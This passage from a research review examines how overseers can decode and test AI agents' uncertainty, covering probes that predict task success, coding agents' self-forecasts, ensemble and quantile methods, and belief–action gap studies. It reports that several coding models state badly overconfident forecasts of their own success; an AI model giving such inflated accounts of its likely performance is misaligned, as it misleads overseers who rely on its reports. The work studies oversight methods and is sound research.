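Here w is the share of success–failure pairs in which the same model made both attempts at the same task. In the main datasets, w was below 0.07%, so raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1.0 would add only about 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on episodes from Silva and colleagues' dataset, which includes ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. The probes read the activations after one to ten turns and predicted whether the attempt would succeed. The probes' average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance, and for one of the models the data rule out anything above about 0.55. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, also found near-chance prediction within problems in reasoning models. A probe that read the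 activations after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 but a within-problem AUROC of 0.496.

A within-task AUROC near 0.5 early in an attempt may not mean the probe is poor. Before the first output token, all attempts at a task have the same activations, so Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe must give them the same forecast. If the random choice of later tokens decides which attempts succeed, no predictor could do better at that point. More information becomes available as the attempt continues. For agents built on Llama models, the within-task AUROC of a predictor based on behaviour rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

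A forecast of task difficulty helps an overseer decide whether to start a task, but deciding whether to stop an attempt and try again requires information about that attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded episodes to simulate agents with a fixed token budget. With two million tokens, the agents solved 53 tasks when they took them in turn and 167 when they ranked them by another model's success rate and the average token use. Stopping attempts early helped only if the within-task AUROC was at least 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million.

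Ruan and colleagues measured tokens saved rather than tasks solved. They reported AUROC pooled across tasks, so their probes may have mainly detected which tasks were hard. They ran four or eight episodes per task, which would be enough to calculate AUROC within each task. A later section covers whether such probes detect anything in the model beyond what could be inferred from the question alone.

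### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An overseer without access to the activations can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour and colleagues did this for three coding models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate copy of the model estimated the chance of success before the work began or after reading the finished code. The copy could inspect the project but not run the tests.

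| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were badly overconfident, and seeing the finished code didn't improve the ranking. The apparent drop in AUROC may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, a 2025 study in which models gave new estimates after each tool call, also reports overconfidence.

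Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT's forecasts from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC was still 0.58. The corrected forecasts are therefore much like the constant 70% forecast: calibrated, but giving an overseer little information about any particular task.

Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs also made its forecasts less optimistic. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount for successes and failures, which did not help distinguish the two. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more for failures, and their AUROCs rose to 0.57 and 0.64, though these gains could be due to chance. Forecasts made during the work were no better. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, and it fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed.

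In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to better forecast whether it will succeed. The agent plays ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and states its confidence c at each step. It earns an extra reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is one minus the Brier score, so the expected extra reward is highest when c is the true probability of success.

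Across four versions of the training, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from the agents learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful episodes, and the agents' average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

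For the first three steps, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful episodes rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The gain came mainly from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. The within-task AUROC didn't improve in ALFWorld, but it rose by 0.07 for the first three steps in a second game.

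Hathidara also tested a forecast that depends only on the step number and falls as the episode goes on. Failed episodes last longer, so most late steps belong to failures. Over all steps, this forecast had an AUROC at least as high as that of any trained agent. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and that averaging over all stages of an episode can hide overconfidence near the end. Comparing forecasts made at the same step avoids both problems.

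### Uncertainty lost between agents

In many systems, one agent passes a search query, a plan or an answer to another without any indication of how uncertain it was, so the receiving agent can't use even a good estimate of that uncertainty. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that each choose among three search queries. One gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and the other 36%, 34% and 30%. Both send the same top query, so the receiving agent can't tell a firm choice from a near tie.

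Shi and colleagues tested how much of this uncertainty is preserved in different messages from a language model. They had a small model search the web and answer each question 20 times, and they labelled a question uncertain if the semantic entropy of the answers was high. They then tried to predict the label from each type of message. The answer and the model's hidden activations together gave better predictions than the answer alone, the answer with a confidence score, or the answer with a description of the uncertainty in words.

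A single number can still carry the information. The label comes from one, the semantic entropy, so an agent that received the entropy could reproduce the label perfectly. The confidence score in the experiment was evidently a poor substitute. A calibrated chance of success might be more useful to the receiving agent than either number, because answers can agree and still be wrong. But the agent wouldn't know why the sender was uncertain, and it may need to know that to choose between rewording the query and looking for another source.

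## Separating chance in the world from the agent's ignorance

An agent can make the same forecast whether its uncertainty comes from chance in the world or from its own ignorance. Suppose it is about to press a button for the first time. In one environment, a fair coin toss determines whether each press succeeds. In another, a fixed rule makes every press succeed or every press fail, and the agent has no evidence about which. In both, the agent should forecast a 50% chance of success on the first press. Because there are only two possible results, that number specifies the whole outcome distribution, so no analysis of the forecast can distinguish the two environments.

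The difference appears in a forecast for two presses. After one success, the forecast for the next press stays at 50% with the coin but rises to 100% with the rule. Separating chance from ignorance therefore takes more than one prediction, either from several models or from one model before and after it receives new information.

### The law of total variance

Suppose several models fit the agent's experience equally well. Let M be the correct model and let Y be the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The law of total variance divides the uncertainty about Y into two parts:

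Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The first term is the average variance within a model. It would remain even if the agent knew which model was correct, so it represents chance. The second term is the variance between the models' predictions, which represents the agent's ignorance.

If a model predicts success with probability p, the variance of the outcome under that model is p(1 − p). If two equally plausible models predict 0.9 and 0.1, the variance within each is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Their average prediction is 0.5, and each differs from it by 0.4, so the variance between them is 0.4² = 0.16. If both models predict 0.5, the variance within each is 0.25 and the variance between them is 0.

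| Predictions | Average | Within models | Between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

An investigation could help in the first case but probably not in the second, and an overseer can't tell the two apart from the average forecast alone. But the accuracy of the split between chance and ignorance depends on the set of models. If both predict 0.5 because neither has discovered the rule behind the button, the calculation attributes all of the uncertainty to chance.

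### Ensembles and dropout

The usual way to get several models is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and sometimes learn from different samples of the data. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) applies this to automated driving, measuring chance by the spread of the return distribution and ignorance by the disagreement between networks. Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one.

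Networks with the same design and data can also make the same mistake, and then they disagree too little to reveal their ignorance. Averaging them doesn't reliably remove their errors either, since most of the false trade-offs in Prasad's audit remained after averaging over five networks.

Ensembles also count uncertainty about hidden states as chance. In the Tiger problem, five well-trained networks given one clue would all assign 80% probability to the tiger being on the left. The variance between their predictions is zero, so the outcome's whole variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 counts as chance. But the tiger is already behind one of the doors, and the agent could learn more about which one by listening again, though not by training longer.

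Disagreement within an ensemble shows what the training data leave open, but a particular agent may not represent that uncertainty, so there may be nothing to decode. If the data support predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 equally well, an agent that predicts 0.9 may not represent 0.1 as a possibility.

Dropout gets its different predictions from a single network. During training, the algorithm switches off a random selection of units at every step. An engineer can keep doing this after training, run the same input many times, and measure how much the predictions vary. This takes little computation, but the variation need not measure ignorance. Suppose a network predicts a payoff that is always 1 by adding up the contributions of 100 identical units, each of which dropout switches off half the time. The squared error is lowest when every active unit contributes 2/101, and the predictions then have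 a standard deviation of 10/101, or about 0.1. Although there is nothing left to learn, the standard deviation is the same after a million examples as after a thousand, because it depends on the number of units and the dropout rate.

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares ensembles and dropout with deep kernel learning and evidential networks. Deep kernel learning relates a new state to the training states through learned features. Its uncertainty grows far from the training data, but it doesn't separate chance from ignorance. Evidential networks separate the two with a single network, which outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. The spread of that distribution represents ignorance, and the variances represent chance.

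### What the spread of a quantile network contains

The spread of a QR-DQN agent's quantiles is an unreliable measure of chance in unfamiliar states, even though the quantiles are trained to represent chance. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) explain in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that little data constrains the quantile estimates in these states, so each one may be wrong by a different amount, and these errors add to the spread.

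Their remedy uses several networks. Let y_i be a network's estimate of the i-th quantile. They define

Ignorance = the variance of y_i between networks, averaged over i

Chance = the variance over i of the networks' average y_i

The chance part and the ignorance part add up to the total variance. Suppose an action always returns 5, but one network puts the 25% and 75% quantiles at 4 and 6, and another puts them at 6 and 4. Within each network, the variance is 1. Averaging each quantile across the networks gives 5 for both, so the chance part is correctly zero and the ignorance part is 1. Applying the law of total variance to each network as a whole would instead give a chance part of 1 and an ignorance part of zero, because both networks have the same mean.

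This method has its own bias. The two models that predict success with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 agree on the lowest tenth of the quantiles, which are all 0, and on the highest tenth, which are all 1. On the middle 80%, the first model's quantiles are 1 and the second's are 0. Clements and colleagues' definitions therefore give 0.05 for chance and 0.20 for ignorance, compared with 0.09 and 0.16 from the law of total variance. If either model is right, the true variance from chance is 0.09, so their method underestimates it in this case. "Aleatoric uncertainty" may therefore mean different quantities in different papers.

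To save computation, they use only two networks and pull the weights of each towards a different random point during training. They estimate ignorance by half the average squared difference between matching quantiles, and chance by the covariance between the two sets of quantiles. Both estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far off. For the certain return of 5 above, the estimates are 2 for ignorance and −1 for chance, though a variance can't be negative. With many quantiles, such errors cancel out as long as they are independent, which they aren't if a network overestimates all its quantiles together. In a toy problem, the outputs of a network with 10 units per layer were strongly correlated and gave poor estimates of ignorance. With 100 units per layer, the estimates were close to those from an ensemble of 20 networks.

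Clements and colleagues tested the estimates in a small gridworld with a cliff. The route along the edge had a higher average return, 4.8, but wind knocked the agent off the cliff with probability 5%. The safe route always returned 4. Two cautious agents subtracted half the standard deviation due to chance from each action's mean return. One estimated that standard deviation from the spread of a single set of quantiles, and the other from the covariance of two sets. Both learned to take the safe route, but the agent with a single set took longer to learn and fell more often. The researchers attribute this to the agent overestimating the variation due to chance.

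The cliff test measures falls, not the accuracy of either estimate. Another limitation, which matters more for larger tasks, is that disagreement between the networks measures their ignorance about a one-step target rather than about the whole return, because they learn from predictions for the next state. Two networks could agree closely on an action whose later consequences neither has learned.

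### Distributions over values

A distribution over returns and a distribution over values can look the same but mean different things. The value of a state is its average return. If the agent knew the environment's dynamics exactly, the value would be a single number, even if the returns were random. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) treats the value as uncertain because the agent doesn't know the dynamics. Each sample from the paper's distribution over values is the average return under one plausible version of the dynamics.

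Suppose an action pays 10 with probability X and nothing otherwise, and X is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its variance is 25. The value is 9 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 16. Of the 25, 16 is therefore due to ignorance and the remaining 9 to chance. If X were known to be 0.5, the return distribution would be the same, but the value would be 5 with certainty.

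Luis and colleagues prove that the value distribution follows an equation much like the distributional Bellman equation, so an algorithm can learn its quantiles with the same pinball loss that QR-DQN uses. As the agent collects data, the plausible versions of the dynamics converge and the value distribution narrows to a single value. Returns can still vary by chance even when the agent knows the dynamics well, so someone who mistook the value distribution for a return distribution would conclude that a risky action was safe.

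The method needs a model of the environment that includes its own uncertainty. For tasks with continuous states, Luis and colleagues use an ensemble of learned models, so mistakes that the models share remain a problem. Their equation for the distribution also makes two strong assumptions: that what the agent learns about the dynamics of one state and action has no bearing on any other, and that no run visits the same state twice. A walking robot violates the first assumption, since one observation about friction applies to every step. When the assumptions fail, the learned distribution is only an approximation.

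### Networks that predict their own error

An approach that takes less computation is to give a network an extra output and train it to predict how wrong its main estimate will be. For a win-or-loss game, the final result is a poor target for this output. If a program's 80% forecasts are calibrated, their average squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which can be calculated from the forecast alone. The extra output could do better only by identifying positions where the 80% is wrong, and the main output could be trained to correct those forecasts directly.

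A short-term error is more informative, because it measures how much the estimate will change over the next few moves. Two positions may both have a 50% forecast, but in one a fight is about to decide the game, so the estimate will soon move close to 0% or 100%, while in the other the game will stay balanced for a long time. According to KataGo's *Releases*, the Go program has reported two numbers of this kind since version 1.12.0, which are the network's estimates of its own uncertainty about a position's winning chances and about its score. An earlier version added a measure of how much the predicted owner of each point on the board varies across the positions examined in the search.

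A tree search can use predicted errors to give less weight to evaluations that are likely to change. Suppose it evaluates one position at 0.6, with a predicted squared error of 0.01, and another at 0.3, with a predicted squared error of 0.04. The plain average is 0.45. Weighting each evaluation by the inverse of its predicted squared error gives the first four times the weight of the second, which raises the average to 0.54.

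Predicted error is an imperfect measure of the network's ignorance, though. An estimate may jump from 50% to 90% because the network had misjudged the position or because the opponent then blundered, and the target is the same in both cases. The same network also produces both the estimate and the predicted error, so both can be wrong in a position unlike any in training.

Rough measures of uncertainty can still guide training. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* starts additional games from highly uncertain positions, plays different moves and averages the results to reduce noise in the labels. This improved sample efficiency by 58.5% early in training on a 9×9 Go board and by 47.3% late in training on the full board. To produce these gains, the measure only needs to pick useful positions, even if it overstates or understates the uncertainty.

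### Using a larger language model as the reference

Training an ensemble of large language models is usually too expensive. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a small model with a larger one trained on the same data. After the words "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is essentially one right continuation, so a model's uncertainty there reflects a lack of knowledge. After "Vänern is", even a perfect model would be uncertain, because the sentence could continue in many ways.

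The researchers selected tokens for which the small model's prediction had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, about as uncertain as an even choice among four to eight tokens. If the larger model's entropy was below about 0.2 bits, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. If the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as chance. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

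The LLaMA experiments used Wikipedia articles created after the training data ended, so that the larger model couldn't have memorised them. The two classes were also balanced by the token just before the prediction. Otherwise the probe could have learned, for example, that almost anything can follow a full stop. The table shows AUROC for probes trained only on Wikipedia.

| Small and larger model | Entropy alone | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, European Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
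|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The small model's entropy does badly partly because the tokens were chosen to fall in the same narrow entropy band. A stronger baseline used the small model's entropy after its output layer had been retrained to imitate the larger model. It reached 0.63 to 0.66 for LLaMA and 0.75 for Pythia, still well below the probes. The probes also succeeded on other kinds of text, which suggests that they don't rely only on word patterns specific to Wikipedia.

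The task was easier than a real application because it excluded every token on which the larger model was moderately uncertain. When Ahdritz and colleagues included these tokens and divided the classes at 1 bit, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from 85% to about 75%.

The paper also tests a method that needs no larger model to make its predictions and resembles pressing the button twice. The small model is shown the prompt with one possible continuation, as if from another document, and then the prompt again. If the model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, the continuation gives it new information and it should copy it, but it should not do so if it has learned that many continuations are possible. In a synthetic task, a small transformer learned to behave this way, and it copied answers whether or not they were correct. On Wikipedia text, the method reached an AUROC of 0.68 to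 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, but only 0.56 without a special marker between the two copies. It failed on the Pythia models.

### What a larger model doesn't know

The main objection to these results is that a larger model is only a stand-in for what can be known. If neither model has learned the birth year of an obscure painter, both are uncertain, and the small model's uncertainty is labeled as chance. A probe trained on such labels learns to classify the two models' shared ignorance as chance. An overseer would find this shared ignorance the hardest kind to detect by other means. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open whether larger reference models would solve it.

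Their probes also cover only tokens on which the small model's output is already uncertain, so they would miss a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer, as in the maths example from Liang and colleagues.

Later work has tried labels that don't depend on another model. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tests four language models on 100 factual questions with known answers, which they should answer, and 100 without, which they should decline. The second set includes questions about nonexistent people, fictional diseases and future events. These labels are more reliable, but they separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones rather than chance from ignorance. The unanswerable set mixes future events, which may have well-defined probabilities, with questions such as a nonexistent person's birth year, where there is nothing to be uncertain about. A detector could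 also do well on these questions by recognising unfamiliar names.

### Adding data or computation

As the agent learns more, its ignorance should shrink but the chance in the world should remain. In the example of two models that predict success with probability 0.9 and 0.1, suppose the first is right and the agent's next two attempts succeed. Bayes' rule raises the probability of that model from 50% to 90% and then to 98.8%.

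| Successes observed | Forecast | Chance | Ignorance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.058 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.098 |

If both models had predicted 0.5, the forecast would have stayed at 0.5 and the variance at 0.25. An engineer could run a similar test on networks that predict returns:

1. Fix the agent's policy, choose a set of test states and record rollouts from them.
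2. Train several ensembles on increasing amounts of data from that policy, such as 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 episodes.
3. Calculate the chance and ignorance parts for the test states at each size.
4. Compare the chance part with the variance of the rollouts, and check the log score of the forecasts on their results.

The ignorance part should approach zero, while the chance part should level off at the variance of the rollouts. If the chance part keeps falling, some of it was ignorance. Networks can also become more certain without becoming more accurate, which the log score helps detect. If the predicted spread shrinks and the score gets worse, the networks have become overconfident. To include uncertainty about hidden states in the variance, the engineer would have to resample those states before each rollout, as with the tiger's position.

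The corresponding test in chess is to run the search for longer from the same position, say for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and see how the estimate changes. If it settles on a forced win, the earlier uncertainty was ignorance. If it stays near 50%, the game may depend on the players' later mistakes, or the search may still be too short to find the answer. In the ending with a pawn against a rook, Leela preferred the drawing move until about 12,000 steps, so a test that stopped at 10,000 would have missed the change.

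Uncertainty that doesn't shrink with more data may therefore still be ignorance. Young's hidden coin is the extreme case, because an agent can learn nothing about one situation from unlimited data about the other. The additional data have to come from the situation that concerns the overseer. If that situation involves a dangerous action, collecting the data requires taking the action, unless a simulator reproduces the danger accurately.

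## Testing whether the decoded uncertainty is the agent's own and guides its actions

A forecast decoded with a probe may not be the agent's own. Suppose a delivery robot crosses carpet and wet tiles equally often and succeeds 90% of the time on carpet and 50% on tiles. When it plans its routes, the robot forecasts a 99% chance of success on both floors. Its activations still differ between the floors because it has to steer differently on each.

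As in the Tiger problem, a probe trained on real outcomes learns how often they happen, not what the agent expects. Here it will give 90% on carpet and 50% on tiles. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.29 for the robot's own. But they don't depend on the probability the robot plans with, and would be the same if it were 60% instead of 99%.

An overseer can use the probe to anticipate failures, but the probe doesn't show whether the robot will slow down on tiles or choose another route because of the danger. Finding out requires checking where the probe's information comes from, then running experiments on the robot's behaviour.

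### Readers of the input and the visible text

The usual baseline is a classifier that reads only the agent's input. It would do as well as the robot's probe, because the camera image is enough to tell carpet from tiles. A language model writes text as it works, so researchers can also compare a probe with a reader of that text.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made both comparisons for Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model answered logic questions that asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The probe used activations up to the 48th token of the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be right, and was applied only to answers that had not stated a conclusion by that token.

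| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the tokens written so far | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| Word counts | 0.641 |
| Proof depth and prompt length | 0.686 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

The probe clearly beat the word counts but not every other text-based method. DeBERTa's result depends heavily on how the responses are labelled, though. The model sometimes gives more than one final answer, and when Kirin labelled each response by the first one instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

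On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.683. Token probabilities combined with six facts about the question did about as well, at 0.681, although one of those facts was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question. Adding the activations to this baseline raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the confidence interval for the increase included zero.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. In 73 such pairs from held-out questions, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, but using word counts instead did so 75% of the time. Both methods may have detected hasty reasoning. The wrong answer came sooner in 78% of all 237 pairs, and the probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the other pairs.

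Matching the accuracy of a predictor that reads the model's reasoning counts less against the decoder than matching one that reads only the question. The model wrote the reasoning, so signs of trouble in it come from the model's own computation. But if the two match, an overseer could forecast the outcome just as well from the reasoning, without access to the activations.

### Control labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this with control tasks. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then trained a probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label.

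For an agent, an engineer could toss a coin for each task and use the result as the label for every attempt at it. If a probe trained on real success has an AUROC of 0.75 on new attempts at the same tasks, and one trained on the coin tosses has 0.70, most of the first probe's accuracy may come from recognising tasks. Testing it on new tasks would prevent task recognition from raising its score.

For probes that pick the best of several finished answers, Kirin used a simpler control: probes trained on shuffled labels. These control probes should have been right 28% of the time, but they were right 33% to 42% of the time, and Kirin could not explain why. During the first run through the layers, a probe on an early layer was right 40% of the time, well above chance but only 6 points above its control. By the fourth run, the difference was 19 points.

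The robot's probe would pass this test, because the relation between floors and falls is real.

### Another network's activations

Another capable network's activations describe an input better than word counts do, so they make a stricter baseline. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used either a language model's own activations or those of another model reading the same question to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

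On the full test sets, a model's own activations predicted its success little or no better than another model's activations did. But the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the maths problems, so a probe that detects whether Llama knows an answer will also predict Qwen's success fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On the factual questions in this subset, a model's own activations predicted its success better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but they still gave no advantage on maths problems.

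Some of the 5% may arise because the other model's probe is at a disadvantage. If that probe partly detects whether its own model will succeed, it is systematically wrong on questions where the two models' results differ. But this disadvantage could exist only if activations contain information specific to one model. The result is therefore good evidence that such information exists for facts, but weaker evidence of how much each model has.

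The robot's probe would fail this check, because any network with the same camera can distinguish carpet from tiles. Failing would not show that the robot lacks its own forecast, since an agent can base its expectations on information available to everyone.

### When the agent's belief is false

When an agent's expectations are correct, they can't be distinguished from outcome frequencies, so the most informative cases are those in which the agent is wrong. For example, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the first digit of the correct sum even when the model wrote a wrong answer. The probes succeeded only in deeper layers, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had done the addition. An overseer who treated such a probe's output as the model's answer would be mistaken.

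A proposed test for agents uses a cliff edge that an agent can cross in three moves, where any slip is fatal. The agent's chance of survival is 0.7³ = 34% if moves slip 30% of the time, and 0.9³ = 73% if they slip 10% of the time. An agent trained at the 30% slip rate and then moved to a world that looks identical but has a 10% rate should still expect a 34% chance of survival, at least until it has had time to learn the new rate.

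Run without further precautions, this test would prove nothing about a probe. A probe trained on outcomes at 30% will report 34% because of its labels, whatever the agent expects, and one trained at 10% will report 73%. The probe has to make its forecast for a floor that its labels never covered:

1. Train an agent without memory on floors of ten colours, each with its own slip rate between 5% and 50%. The blue floor slips 30% of the time. Every level also has a safe route that pays a varying amount, so the agent has a reason to represent the risk.
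2. Train a probe on the outcomes of crossings on the other nine colours.
3. Lower the slip rate on blue to 10% without retraining the agent, and apply the probe to the agent's activations there.
4. Repeat the experiment with each colour left out in turn, and with agents trained on different pairings of colours and slip rates.

If the readings follow the slip rates from each agent's training, they must come from the agent, because the colour blue carries no information about slipping and the probe has no labels for it. If the readings don't follow those rates, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent might store the risk of each colour separately instead of on a common scale that one probe can read. An agent that outputs a return distribution, such as QR-DQN, doesn't need the extra colours, since we can compare its output directly with the two survival rates.

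### Information that a network holds but does not use

Passing all these checks would show that a network holds the information, but not that the information affects its behaviour. Researchers test for that effect by changing the activations and observing what the network does. They can add a vector to the activations, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, or replace them with activations from another run (activation patching).

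Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used patching to study how language models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, probes at the line break after the first line could predict the rhyme word of the second. The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models almost never did, although the probes worked on them too. These models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so the rhyme information at the line break was readable but had no detectable effect.

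Testing an edit also requires a measure that doesn't depend on the probe. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) trained a small version of DreamerV3, a network that predicts what an agent will observe next, and found a direction in its activations that tracks how often its recent predictions were wrong. Removing this direction lowered the probe's score far more than removing random directions did, but this was guaranteed because a linear probe's score depends only on the activations along its own direction. A second measure, the decision whether to check a real observation, was also calculated from the probe's score. The accuracy of the network's next prediction, which doesn't depend on the probe, did not clearly change.

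### The belief–action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined whether an agent's moves fit its decoded beliefs. GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a text game on a 9×9 grid. Before each move, the model saw the whole grid and whether it was carrying the key, but nothing from earlier steps. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 episodes. They also forced the model to choose a move before reasoning, to compare its state before and after reasoning.

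Probes read the activations at the last three tokens before the reasoning and the last three tokens of the reasoning. The researchers combined the probes' probabilities for the agent's location, the key and the door into a belief q over the game's 142 possible states. To estimate what the agent was trying to reach, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the state values that best explain the agent's moves.

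Let v(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s. The expected regret of the chosen action a, under the decoded belief, is

Δ = E_q[max_b v(s, b) − v(s, a)]

where b ranges over all the available actions. It is the sum of two parts:

R = max_b E_q[v(s, b)] − E_q[v(s, a)]

I = E_q[max_b v(s, b)] − max_b E_q[v(s, b)]

R is the belief–action gap, the loss from not taking the best action under the decoded belief. I is the value of perfect information, the gain from learning the true state before choosing.

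In the Tiger problem, suppose the agent is 80% sure that the tiger is on the left and opens the right-hand door. Opening that door is worth −12 on average, while listening is worth −1, counting only its immediate reward. An agent that knew where the tiger was would get 10. R is therefore −1 − (−12) = 11, I is 10 − (−1) = 11, and the total regret is 22.

The table gives the averages for all decisions and for the 762 decisions in states that the probes had not trained on.

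| | All, before reasoning | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs become less certain.

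Much of this uncertainty probably comes from the probes rather than the model. The model sees the entire grid, so the correct belief is always certain. In new states, the location probe identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, and a less accurate probe will usually spread its probability more widely. The location may still be available elsewhere in the network, since the last tokens of the reasoning may mostly represent the chosen move.

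The difference between familiar and new states supports the same conclusion. From the figures in the table, the average entropy before reasoning was about 1.09 in states the probes had trained on and 2.79 in new ones. This distinction applies only to the probes, because the researchers chose which states to train them on, so it should not affect how uncertain the model is.

A blurred probe can also shrink the belief–action gap by itself. Suppose moving right is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0 in one square, and the reverse is true in the next. An agent in the first square moves left. If the probe is certain of the square, R is 1 and I is 0. If the probe divides its probability equally between the two squares, both moves are worth 0.5, so R falls to 0 and I rises to 0.5, even though the agent has made the same mistake. In the published averages, R also falls and I also rises. The researchers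 also report results for the 2,465 decisions where every probe's most likely answer was correct, but entropy rose there too, from 1.106 to 1.811, so these results don't rule out blurring as the cause.

The estimated values add further doubt because, in states held out from the fit, they predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Random guessing among the four moves would get 25%.

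The study's evidence from direct questions is easier to interpret. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a move. The preferred move changed in 682 cases, but the accuracy of the model's answers about its surroundings changed in only 14 of them. However, asking a question may make the model work out something it had not used in its decision.

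### Editing the text and the activations

Okcu and colleagues also altered the model's reasoning. When they combined the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the borrowed reasoning and 13% to 17% to its original move. Adding a sentence that recommended the second most likely move changed the model's preference in every case where it had given the eventual move a probability below 70%. When that probability was above 95%, the added sentence still changed the preference 62.5% of the time.

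Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers made these edits at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how decided the model was (rank correlation 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on the length of the reasoning). Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more than a random vector did. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move, while replacing all of them produced it in 20.8% of cases.

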